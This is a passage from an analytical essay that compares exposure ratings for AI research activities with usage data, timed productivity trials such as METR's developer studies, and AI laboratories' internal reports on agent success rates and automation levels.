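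Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's research messages, and writing and communication 27%, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). Data analysis ranked first in Anthropic's study. The two companies used different categories, and one counted messages while Anthropic counted sessions, so the rankings may differ more because of the methods than because the scientists used AI differently.

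The results on ideas also differ widely. OpenAI reports that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, while only 4.2% of Claude sessions went to ideation. The 68% counts people, and three messages during the study were enough to qualify, or about 1% of the roughly 320 messages the average participant sent. Those scientists also weren't necessarily using ChatGPT to choose their direction. They asked it to refine an idea they already had in about 36% of the messages about ideas, and to propose research questions in only 23%.

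Liao and colleagues also measured how often scientists had to follow up on the AI's output to clarify, check or revise it. Scientists did so after about a third of requests, and within the same task they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. Follow-ups take time, so the speed-up can differ between requests within one task, which is a problem for any rating that gives the whole task a single label.

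OpenAI asked 251 of the participants how much time AI saved them. They estimated that the same work at the same quality would have taken about 1.9 times as long without AI. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that the estimate was nearly 3 times as long for research coding and twice as long for ideation. At face value, these estimates support the E1 label for experiment code and count against rating the choice of directions E0, if "ideation" covers that choice.

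But these are self-estimates by people who had signed up for free AI access. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told *Nature* that people, especially AI enthusiasts, are bad at judging their own productivity. About 45% of those surveyed said the time they spent checking or correcting answers limited the AI's value, and it isn't clear how much of that time they subtracted from their estimates.

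Google's survey gives a much lower figure for scientists' work as a whole. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), scientists reported saving just under seven hours a week. Someone who works 40 hours and saves seven would otherwise need 47, which is a speed-up of less than 1.2x. The surveys used different questions, and Google's figure is an average over the whole week, including work that AI can't help with. Even so, the difference between 1.2x and 1.9x is large enough that neither number should be used in a forecast without supporting timed evidence.

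### How the research activities compare

Only three of the ten research activities match Anthropic's categories closely enough to compare use with working time. On Claude, the ratio of use to time is 2.0 for writing, 1.2 for data analysis and 0.6 for ideation. If ideation stands in for choosing directions, the three activities fall in the same order on beta (1, 0.5 and 0) and on the ability scores (1.32, 1.24 and 0.97). The feedback ratings are low for all three, so they predict no difference.

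This is only weak evidence for beta and the ability scores, because a random ranking of three activities would match one time in six. On Claude Code, analysis moves ahead of writing, which neither rating predicts. The categories also pool every field of science, and a biologist's data analysis may have little in common with comparing two training runs.

More usage data would solve only some of these problems. Google's study of 15 million interactions with its Gemini models also finds that scientists use them for analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, so the broad pattern isn't limited to one company's customers. But heavy use doesn't show that AI saves time. Scientists may use it for writing because it saves hours, or because it improves their English without saving any time. Mouchel and colleagues regard usage as an important check on exposure ratings but not a substitute for them,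 because usage depends on the platform and on who has adopted AI.

The records are least informative about troubleshooting infrastructure and monitoring runs, two of the activities that would best distinguish between the ratings. Few biologists or physicists look after large training runs, so studies of scientists in general probably include very little of this work. The best records of it are inside the AI laboratories.

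## Testing the ratings with timed experiments

The most direct test of an "exposed" label is to time people on comparable tasks with and without AI, randomly assigning which tasks they do with it. If people choose for themselves, they may use AI only for tasks it suits, or only when they are stuck. Either habit means that the tasks done with AI differ from the others to begin with.

The experimenter also has to define the tasks in advance. With AI, people may write longer code or split one change into three, so output can rise without anyone saving time. Because the rubric requires equal quality, someone other than the worker should check the result.

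### METR's 2025 trial

METR ran a trial of this kind on coding between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. Each developer listed real work that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each item would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether to allow AI for each item.

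The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When METR allowed AI, the developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Another developer usually reviewed the finished code, and the recorded time included any revisions after the review.

Tasks took 19% longer when METR allowed AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR reports the change in time, which converts to a speed-up as follows:

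$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{change in time}}$$

A 19% increase is therefore a speed-up of 0.84x. The table compares it with the forecasts and with the rubric's threshold.

| | Change in time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for an exposed label | −50% | 2x |
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% | 1.6x |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 1.6x |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.3x |
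| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25x |
| Measured result | +19% | 0.84x |

All three groups expected AI to save time, even though the economists and machine learning experts knew the study's design and METR paid them more for accurate answers. After finishing the work, the developers still believed that AI had helped, which is a good reason to time people instead of asking them. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a reasonable idea of which tasks would take longer, but not of how AI would affect the time they took.

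All the average forecasts were below a 2x speedup. Treating the "exposed" label for coding as a forecast for this trial would have produced a larger error than the economists' forecast did.

METR labeled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds to see how developers spent their time. With AI, they spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking for information, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown: too much optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge the AI lacked. The trial was too small to establish how much each contributed.

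### What the slowdown counts against

How seriously a slowdown in coding counts against the rubric depends on the label the tasks deserved. Coding is the rubric's clearest case of exposure, but these projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, so a careful rater using the August 2023 rubric would have labeled most of the tasks E2.

An E2 label doesn't specify when the added software will exist, so the trial can't refute it. But Cursor's agent was already software of that kind, since it could search a codebase, edit files and run commands. A forecaster who expected a 2x speedup in coding as soon as such software existed would have been wrong in early 2025.

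A blanket E1 label for coding holds up less well. The confidence interval excludes even a small speed-up for these developers and tools. However, the rubric is written for a worker of average expertise, and METR's developers knew their projects extremely well. The slowdown was larger on tasks they were more familiar with. Someone who maintains a laboratory's main training code is in a similar position, but a researcher writing a short script for one experiment is not.

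The result also bears on how raters choose their labels. Eloundou and colleagues found in their trial labeling that the half-time threshold closely matched whether a model could do the core of a task. METR had preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often do the core of tasks on several of these projects without help, but the agents typically left out documentation, tests or formatting that the projects required. A rater who assumed that this would halve the time would have been badly wrong, because the projects had strict standards and people had to spend time finishing the missing parts.

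AI has helped much more on small, self-contained exercises. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked programmers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as people type, took about 56% less time, a speed-up of 2.3x. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), AI cut the median time for a Java task by 30.7%, a speed-up of 1.4x.

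Becker and colleagues object that the web server is unrepresentative of software work and probably resembles much of the code that models are trained on. The programmers could also use automatic tests to see when they had finished, so they had little checking to do. The web server would be E1 under the rubric and most of METR's tasks E2, so the difference between 2.3x and 0.84x fits the distinction between self-contained code and changes to a large codebase. But the trials also differed in their tools and participants, so the codebase may not explain the whole gap.

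### The February 2026 update

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. By February 2026 it had data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the raw results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* but warned that they were unreliable.

| Developers | Change in time | Confidence interval | Speed-up |
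|---|---|---|---|
| Returning from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.2x |
| Newly recruited | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Even the favorable ends of these intervals are speed-ups of only 1.6x and 1.2x. METR thinks the true speed-ups were probably larger, because developers kept some of the work that AI helped with most out of the trial. The figures therefore add less evidence against a 2x speed-up for coding on established projects than they appear to.

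Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to work without AI. METR attributes the refusals and withheld tasks mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI, and partly to the lower pay.

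A few missing tasks can greatly change the measured speed-up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take three hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take two and a half hours each and the other two take 18 minutes each. The true speed-up is 30 hours divided by 20.6, or about 1.5x. If the developer withholds the two tasks that AI does quickly, METR measures 24 hours divided by 20, or 1.2x. Randomizing the remaining tasks correctly doesn't fix this, because the two tasks with the largest speed-up are not in the experiment.

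Some developers also ran several agents at once. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes writing the request, works on something else for 30 minutes while the agent runs, and then spends 20 minutes checking the code. The task still took an hour of clock time, so the speed-up is 1x. But the developer worked on it for only 30 minutes, so the speed-up in working time is 2x, which just meets the rubric's threshold. Working time is the better measure for testing exposure, but developers told METR that it was hard to report when they kept switching between tasks.

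Quality also varied, as some developers said they wrote different amounts of documentation or tests depending on whether they had AI. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if METR had assigned it to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. That is probably right, given the direction of the selection effects and what developers told METR in interviews. But both intervals include no change, so they don't establish a speedup on their own, and METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of any speedup.

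### A fixed task and two models

One way to avoid these problems is to give everyone the same task and let everyone use AI. METR tried this in a pilot, which Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6.

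Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8x. All participants worked with AI, and none could withhold the task. Comparing the time needed to reach the same result also accounts for quality, at least as far as the script's running time measures it. But this was a small methodological trial on one task, and METR publishes such notes with less review than its full research.

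The pilot is particularly relevant because optimizing a training script is one of the ten activities rated earlier. It is doubtfully E2 and has a high feedback rating, so both ratings allow for a large gain. However, 1.8x is the gain from replacing an older model, not the gain over working without AI. If $T_0$, $T_{\text{Opus}}$ and $T_{\text{Fable}}$ are the times needed to reach the same result without AI and with each model, then

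$$\frac{T_0}{T_{\text{Fable}}} = \frac{T_0}{T_{\text{Opus}}} \times \frac{T_{\text{Opus}}}{T_{\text{Fable}}} = 1.8 \times \frac{T_0}{T_{\text{Opus}}}$$

Fable 5 would therefore reach the rubric's threshold if Opus 4.6 made people just 1.11 times as fast as they would be alone. That seems likely for a task where software can test every attempt, but the pilot didn't measure it, and AI tools don't always help. In METR's first trial, early-2025 tools slowed people to 0.84x. If Opus 4.6 did the same, Fable 5's total speedup over working alone would be 1.5x, below the threshold.

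The speed-up also depends on the target people have to reach. Optimization usually gets harder as the easy gains run out. Suppose participants with Opus 4.6 had cut the script's running time by 40% after four hours and by 44% after eight. A model that got people to 44% in four hours would count as a 2x speed-up, although its users would be only four percentage points ahead at that time. With an easier target, the speed-up might be quite different.

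METR saw a related pattern when it compared agents working alone with human experts on seven machine learning research tasks. All the agents, which used 2024 models, beat the experts when both had two hours, but the experts did better than the best agent when both had eight. Two-hour and eight-hour trials could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same task.

### When Fable 5 disappeared

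A natural experiment with Fable 5 gave a much less impressive result than METR's pilot. In June 2026, a US export control directive made the model unavailable for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 on public projects with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 throughout. During the suspension, about three quarters of the former Fable 5 users' proposed code changes named Opus 4.8 instead.

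The share of changes that entered the project within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (95% interval: −1.4 to 4.3). The developers also didn't slow down when they lost access to it. They proposed 4.8 changes a day before its release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it returned.

These figures measure finished changes, not working time, so a developer who made the same changes in half the hours would have the same figures. The acceptance rate was also already above 90%, which left little room for it to rise. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the developer who wrote the change also merged it 95% of the time. Acceptance is therefore a much weaker check on quality than it was in METR's first trial, where another developer usually reviewed the code.

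Hua's result is still some evidence against assuming that a 1.8x speed-up on one script carries over to everyday coding. If developers had become that much faster and kept working the same hours, they would probably have proposed more or larger changes. But they had used Fable 5 for only three days before losing it, and Opus 4.8 is newer than the model in METR's pilot, so the true difference was probably smaller to begin with.

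### Reproducing published results

Among timed studies of machine learning work, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the rubric's test. It reports a small randomized experiment on reproduction, which means rerunning a paper's code to see whether it gives the published results. The experiment used 20 machine learning and social science papers. Some participants worked alone and others with an AI agent.

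The agent more than halved the average completion time, a statistically significant difference. The true speed-up was probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit before the participant finished, while every session with the agent finished in time.

A time limit can lower the measured speed-up. Suppose five people work without AI. Four take 1.5, 2, 2 and 2.5 hours, and the fifth would need six but has to stop at three. The recorded average is 2.2 hours instead of 2.8. If people with the agent average 1.1 hours, the recorded speed-up is 2.0x and the true one is 2.5x.

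Reproduction isn't one of the ten rated activities, but it overlaps with troubleshooting, since much of the work is getting unfamiliar software to run. Under the 2023 rubric it would be E2, because the model needs access to the files and a way to run the code. That label predicts a 2x speed-up with an agent. The speed-up also fits a high feedback rating, because the researcher can compare the output with the published numbers.

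The speed-up is surprisingly modest, given that the best agents working alone succeeded on 97% to 100% of the 39 similar tasks in a corrected benchmark. In the earlier formula, $S = T/(c + (1-p)T)$, the speed-up is about $T/c$ when the success rate $p$ is near 1. A 2x speed-up would then mean that people still spent half the original time on requests, checks and perhaps waiting.

A finding by Nadgir and colleagues may explain part of this. In repeated runs, five agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32%, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing. A person who can't tell which results are wrong has to check them all. The benchmark may also be easier than the papers in the experiment, because its creators used only papers whose code was known to work.

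### Designing a trial for each activity

A trial of the ratings would need to time several research activities with the same participants, tools and rules. If it could cover only two, troubleshooting infrastructure and writing up would be a good pair, because the feedback ratings rank them in the opposite order from beta and the ability scores. Each activity should have several fixed tasks, since a single task could be unusually easy or hard for AI.

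The hardest part may be finding participants who will work without AI. According to the LessWrong post *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, METR's 2025 measurements are unlikely to be repeated because AI tools are now so common. METR has suggested shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. Participants may be more willing to give up AI for an afternoon than for half their work over several months.

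Another LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes estimating how long tasks would take without AI and timing only the work done with it. With 50 one-hour tasks, testing a new model would cost about $10,000, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in AI research. This would help track progress from one model to the next. But if someone estimates ten hours for a task that would take five without AI, the measured speed-up doubles, so a model that saved no time would appear to give a 2x speed-up.

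METR's first trial gives a rough idea of how many sessions a trial would need. Treating its result as a 95% interval implies that the logarithm of the time a task takes has a standard deviation of about 0.6, after adjusting for the expected length of the task. Suppose each activity has $n$ sessions with AI and $n$ without, and the true speed-ups for two activities are $S_a$ and $S_b$. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level,

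$$n \approx \left(\frac{5.6 \times 0.6}{\ln(S_a/S_b)}\right)^2$$

If AI speeds up one activity by 3x and the other by 1.5x, $n$ is about 24, so the trial needs 96 sessions. If the speed-ups are 2x and 1.5x, $n$ rises to 136 and the total to about 550. Covering all ten activities with that precision would take more than 2,700 sessions, 11 times the number of tasks in METR's first trial. At two hours a session and $150 an hour, pay alone would be about $800,000. These figures assume that sessions are independent, so the real numbers would be higher if AI consistently helps some people more than others.

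The experimenters should record both working time and elapsed time, and keep the models fixed until the trial ends. The raters should submit their labels before anyone sees the results. Graders who don't know which participants had AI should judge the work, looking for errors that an ordinary reader might miss, such as test examples that have leaked into the training data. The experimenters should record participants who reach the time limit as unfinished, rather than use the limit as their completion time.

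Monitoring a training run takes too long to fit into a session, but experimenters could replay the logs of old runs at high speed, add faults at known points, and measure how much attention people need to catch them. Choosing research directions is much harder to test. A panel could grade proposals within days, but its members may disagree about which ones are good. Waiting to see whether the projects succeed would give a better answer, but it could take months or years, and by then researchers would be using different AI models.

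## What AI laboratories report for each research activity

OpenAI and Anthropic have records of work that barely appears in studies of scientists in general, such as watching training runs and fixing computing clusters. Both companies have published separate figures for some research activities. OpenAI's figures measure how much researchers use agents and how often the agents succeed, while Anthropic's measure use, automation levels and the time staff think they spend. None of these figures comes from a timed comparison of work with and without AI, so forecasters have to infer any speed-up.

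### What OpenAI's researchers use agents for

Between January and August 2026, agent use at OpenAI, measured in output tokens, grew in every category of research work. It rose notably for technical help, run monitoring, and code for research and infrastructure. High-level planning remained a very small share of the total.

Token counts are a poor way to compare activities because some activities need more words than others. Suppose an agent checks a three-week training run every five minutes and writes 200 tokens each time. That makes about 6,000 checks and 1.2 million tokens, the same total as 800 research plans of 1,500 tokens each. One monitored run could add more tokens to the usage figures than a year of planning, even if the plans saved more time.

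Growth within a single activity is easier to interpret, although a newer model may write more tokens for the same work. At list prices, the value of the median researcher's daily use rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI warns that such increases can reflect more expensive models and changes in the models' behavior as well as more activity.

OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Some of the growth in technical help and monitoring may therefore come from staff whose main job is to maintain infrastructure.

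For troubleshooting, OpenAI reports evidence other than token counts. Its staff say that agents are very good at fixing problems with the company's research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours for researchers who needed help with their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they posted more requests instead.

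Better documentation or more reliable machines could also have reduced the requests. But the drop is stronger evidence that agents help than a rise in token use is, because useless answers would have sent people back to the support teams. It also suggests that agents save time for the colleagues who would otherwise have answered researchers' questions. Exposure ratings miss this saving because the Eloundou rubric counts only the time of the person doing the task.

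### How OpenAI judges success

For its September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify the outcomes of the tasks that researchers delegated. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time they would have taken a person. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out the uncertain cases could greatly distort the success rate. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 40 clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain. The reported success rate is 40/60, or 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Tasks with clear outcomes also tend to have good feedback, such as getting a failed job to run again. Choosing research directions may produce so few clear outcomes that a success rate would mean very little.

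OpenAI updated its method for the November report. Between March and October, agents' unassisted success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. The rate for tasks of two to four hours rose by almost the same number of percentage points, so the improvement was not limited to shorter tasks.

The success rates for single activities, 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for inference and serving code, are easy to misread. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the second figure as failure on 75% of complex inference coding tasks and claims in the headline that agents "stumble on core software engineering". This overstates the result, because the other 75% can include tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in, and because code that serves models to users is a different activity from experiment code.

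Success rates put some limits on how large a speed-up can be. In the earlier formula, $S = T/(c + (1-p)T)$, the researcher has to redo every failed task from nothing. The speed-up is then at least 2x only if

$$\frac{c}{T} \le p - \frac{1}{2}$$

With a success rate of 0.79, requests and checks can take up to 29% of the time the task would take without AI. With a rate of 0.46 or 0.25, a 2x speed-up is impossible, however quick the checking is. But failed attempts often leave something usable. If they save a fraction $r$ of the work, the condition becomes

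$$\frac{c}{T} \le \frac{1}{2} - (1-p)(1-r)$$

A 25% success rate on serving code doesn't rule out a 2x speed-up, but failed attempts would have to be quite useful. They would have to save at least a third of the work even if requests and checks took no time. If they saved half of it, requests and checks could take up to an eighth of the original time.

The 79% for monitoring may be less impressive than it looks, depending on what counts as a task. Suppose each task is to watch a run for a few hours, and nothing goes wrong in 70% of the tasks. An agent that never raised an alarm would be right 70% of the time. An agent that raised no false alarms and was right 79% of the time would have caught only 30% of the problems. If most of OpenAI's monitoring tasks instead involve runs that have already gone wrong, 79% is a much stronger result.

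### How delegation affects the success rates

A change in what researchers delegate could explain part of the increase since March, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes. How large that part could be follows from the overall rate, which is a weighted average:

$$P = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of delegated tasks that are of kind $k$, and $p_k$ is the agents' success rate on them. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of tasks that are easy to check and 10% of all others. If easy-to-check tasks make up 26% of what researchers delegate, the overall success rate is 23%. If their share rises to 72%, the overall rate rises to 46% even though the agents haven't improved. Such a large shift in seven months seems unlikely, but a shift from 26% to 40% would account for seven points of the 23-point rise.

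OpenAI says researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate. Grouping tasks by length corrects for only part of this shift, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

The comparison between monitoring and serving code has the same weakness. Monitoring is repetitive, so researchers may delegate nearly all of it, while giving agents only the serving code that looks manageable. In that case, agents would do worse than 25% on serving code as a whole. But if researchers make the quick changes themselves and delegate the difficult ones, agents would do better than 25%. OpenAI could find out which is happening by giving agents a random sample of all tasks, including the ones researchers normally do themselves.

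In interviews for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Huang, Seethor, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), the company's engineers and researchers said they tended to delegate to Claude work that was easy to verify, self-contained or boring, and code whose quality didn't matter much. One said they probably wouldn't bother using Claude for a task they expected to take less than ten minutes. There was also a complaint about the effort of giving Claude the background that staff already have about their team's code.

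Huang and colleagues point out that these criteria resemble the explanations for the slowdown in METR's 2025 trial, such as large codebases and developers who knew them well. People who delegate by these criteria avoid many of the tasks that slowed METR's developers, so AI should look better on the work they delegate than on randomly assigned work.

### Time and output at Anthropic

Huang and colleagues surveyed 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic in August 2025, when the company's most capable models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Of the respondents, 55% used Claude daily for debugging, 42% for understanding existing code and 37% for implementing new features. They used it less often for high-level design and planning, data science, and front-end development (building the parts of software that users see).

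These percentages measure use, so they depend partly on how common each kind of work is. Nearly every engineer has bugs to fix, but many have no data to analyze on a given day. Huang and colleagues think this is why data science ranked low, whereas design and planning ranked low because people seemed to keep that work for themselves.

The survey also asked how Claude had changed the time people spent on each category of task and the amount they produced. In almost every category, time fell slightly and output rose considerably more. The fall in time can understate the speed-up, because the question covered all the time a person spent on a category such as debugging, rather than the time per bug. Someone who fixes each bug faster may fix more bugs and spend almost as long on debugging as before.

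Let $t$ be the time spent on a category with Claude divided by the time spent without it, and let $q$ be the same ratio for output. The speed-up per unit of output is then

$$S = \frac{q}{t}$$

If debugging time fell by 10% and output rose by 40% (both invented figures), the speed-up would be 1.4/0.9, or about 1.6x. If output doubled instead, the speed-up would be about 2.2x. The survey is therefore compatible with large speed-ups, provided the extra output is as difficult and as good as the rest.

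That condition probably doesn't hold. Staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't have been done otherwise, including interactive dashboards, documentation and exploratory projects. If people take on work only once AI makes it easier, they presumably value it less than the work they were already doing.

Work that staff would not otherwise have done could account for much of the reported productivity gain. On average, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive because of it, up from 28% and 20% a year earlier. The 27% of Claude-assisted work that was new equals about 16% of all work (0.27 × 0.59). If that share refers to output, removing it leaves 1.5 × 0.84, or 1.26 times the original output, so the gain on work people would have done anyway would be about 26%.

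People's answers about time also clustered at opposite extremes, which the averages don't show. Some people spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up its code or understand code they hadn't written. Others spent longer for better reasons, such as testing more thoroughly. Huang and colleagues thought that the people who saved time might be those who gave Claude tasks they could check quickly. This would fit the idea that speed-up depends on feedback, but their impression came from people's explanations, and they didn't measure the relationship.

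The sample may well lean toward enthusiasts. Sixty-eight people answered a general invitation on internal channels, and of the people the researchers contacted directly, only 31% replied. The answers weren't anonymous, and all the respondents worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The company also has harder evidence. Its engineers merged 67% more code changes per day when it adopted Claude Code across its engineering organization. That supports a real increase in output, although engineers may also have started splitting their work into smaller changes.

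Later estimates are much higher. According to gentic.news, the median respondent in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff estimated that their output with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, was about four times what it would otherwise be. If working hours stayed the same, that would be a 4x speed-up by the formula above, but the poll has the same problem with new and less valuable work.

### Planning, judgment and review

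Staff in the 2025 survey reported the smallest productivity gains for design and planning. In interviews, they consistently said they handled strategic thinking themselves, along with design decisions that needed "taste" or knowledge of the organization.

Usage records suggest this was already changing. Huang and colleagues analyzed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. The share that involved designing or planning code rose from 1.0% to 9.9%, and the share that involved implementing new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%. The method can't measure absolute growth in either activity. Planning how to structure a program is also much narrower than deciding which experiment should get a month of computing, so the increase in code planning is consistent with the minimal share OpenAI found for high-level planning.

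Anthropic tested research judgment more directly, according to gentic.news, by comparing the next step a model proposed during a research session with the step a person chose. The best model's step was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The first result is about chance, but the second is a clear advantage if the judging was reliable.

This comparison measures the quality of a decision, not use, success on a whole task, automation level or time. A researcher might need only a minute to choose the next step, so a better suggestion may save time only later, when the researcher avoids a dead end. Choosing the next step in a session is also a much smaller decision than choosing a research direction.

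According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers criticized agents' research judgment in interviews for the November report and credited people with the sampled ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model. But they said that Codex had helped generate key insights for the early training of GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

Faster coding can also create more work for whoever checks the code. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and one person in the 2025 interviews estimated that at least 70% of their work had shifted to reviewing and revising code. If AI saves a programmer two hours on a change but adds 30 minutes to a colleague's review, measuring only the programmer's time would overstate the net saving by a third.

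### Anthropic's automation index

The September 2026 automation index, from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, gives each task a level and weights the tasks by human working time. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. This level is almost the same as level 4 on Epoch AI's scale.

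박정환 (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary, gives the results for August 2026. Claude led 26% of the work, more than 90% was at level 3 or above, and nothing was at level 5. Subtraction gives the other shares in this table:

| Automation level | Share of work |
|---|---|
| 5: Claude works fully autonomously | 0% |
| 4: Claude leads | 26% |
| 3: Claude and people collaborate | More than 64% |
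| Below 3 | Less than 10% |

If $h_i$ is the working time for task $i$ and $a_i$ is its automation level, the headline figure is

$$\text{share led by Claude} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,a_i \ge 4} h_i}{\sum_i h_i}$$

The share of work that Claude leads depends on whether tasks are weighted by the hours people spent on them before AI or the hours they spend now. Suppose two tasks each used to take ten hours a week, and Claude now leads one of them, which cuts it to two hours. Claude then leads 50% of the work by the old hours, but only 17% (2 of 12 hours) by the current ones. An index based on current hours could therefore stay low because automation saves so much time.

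The headline figure, which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, also depends on a single cutoff. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised them to that level, so the increase doesn't mean that Claude did 26 times as much of the work.

Claude did much of the rating, so errors around that line are harder to rule out. Separate instances investigated the tasks and assigned the levels, but instances of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. For example, if the written records showed only the finished code, both might credit Claude with a design that two engineers had worked out in conversation.

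Most of the work is rated level 3, so small rating errors could change the result considerably. If a fifth of that work should have been rated level 4, Claude would lead about 39% of the total or slightly more. If half of the work rated level 4 should have been rated level 3, Claude would lead only 13%. The trend could also be wrong if the judge changed between February and August, because a newer model may apply the same definitions differently. Rating the records from both months with the same model would test this.

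박정환 says that outside verification would require a common method, and a check on the judge by a third party or another company's model. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organizations to monitor measures such as the index, but the public may not see the evidence these evaluators can access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns the overall pace of research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

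Even an accurate automation level wouldn't measure how much AI speeds up a task. In a case The Rundown AI describes, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The automation level would be the same whether the engineer decided in a minute or first spent most of an hour understanding the fault.

Anthropic also reported safety research separately, but measured computing power instead of working time. In one week of July 2026, safety research received 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, but 12% of the part used for AI-led work. The share of safety computing power that went to AI-led work was therefore twice the share for AI research and development as a whole. This is weak evidence against the expectation that AI will take over capabilities research first, because it covers only a week and a few large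 automated tests could have produced the difference.

### Matching the figures to the ten activities

The table matches the laboratories' figures to the activities rated earlier, but some of the matches are loose. "Data science" in the Anthropic survey includes making charts as well as interpreting results, and choosing the next step in a session is only part of designing an experiment.

| Activity | Figure | What it measures |
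|---|---|---|
| Choosing directions | Minimal share of agent tokens at OpenAI | Use |
| Designing experiments | Model's next step beat the human choice 64% of the time at Anthropic | Quality of a decision |
| Writing experiment code | 37% of surveyed Anthropic staff used Claude daily for new features | Use |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% unassisted at OpenAI | Success |
| Troubleshooting infrastructure | Fewer requests for human help at OpenAI | Use, indirectly |
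| Monitoring runs | 79% unassisted at OpenAI | Success |
| Analyzing results | Less frequent Claude use for data science at Anthropic | Use |

None of these figures is specific to reading papers, optimizing a training script or writing up results. The survey covered coding tasks, so it would have missed most reading and writing.

The success rates for monitoring and serving code are the safest pair to compare because they come from the same company and period. The survey figures for new features and data science also share a source, but they measure only how often people used Claude. They are from August 2025, before OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks, and they cover different models at a different company. Comparing the 37% for new features with the 79% for monitoring therefore doesn't establish which activity AI helps more.

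## Where the ratings were right, where they were wrong, and why

Only a few published measurements match the ten research activities closely enough to compare with their ratings. The table compares the predictions with three kinds of evidence. "Use" is an activity's share of research sessions on Claude divided by its share of scientists' working time. "Success" is the unassisted success rate of OpenAI's agents, and "speed-up" comes from experiments that timed people with and without AI. An empty cell means no published figure fits the activity, and a question mark again means a careful rater could have chosen differently.

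| Activity | Beta | Ability score | Feedback | Use | Success | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading papers | 0.5 | 1.32 ? | Medium | | | |
| Choosing directions | 0 ? | 0.97 | Low | 0.6 | | |
| Designing experiments | 1 ? | 0.97 | Low ? | | | |
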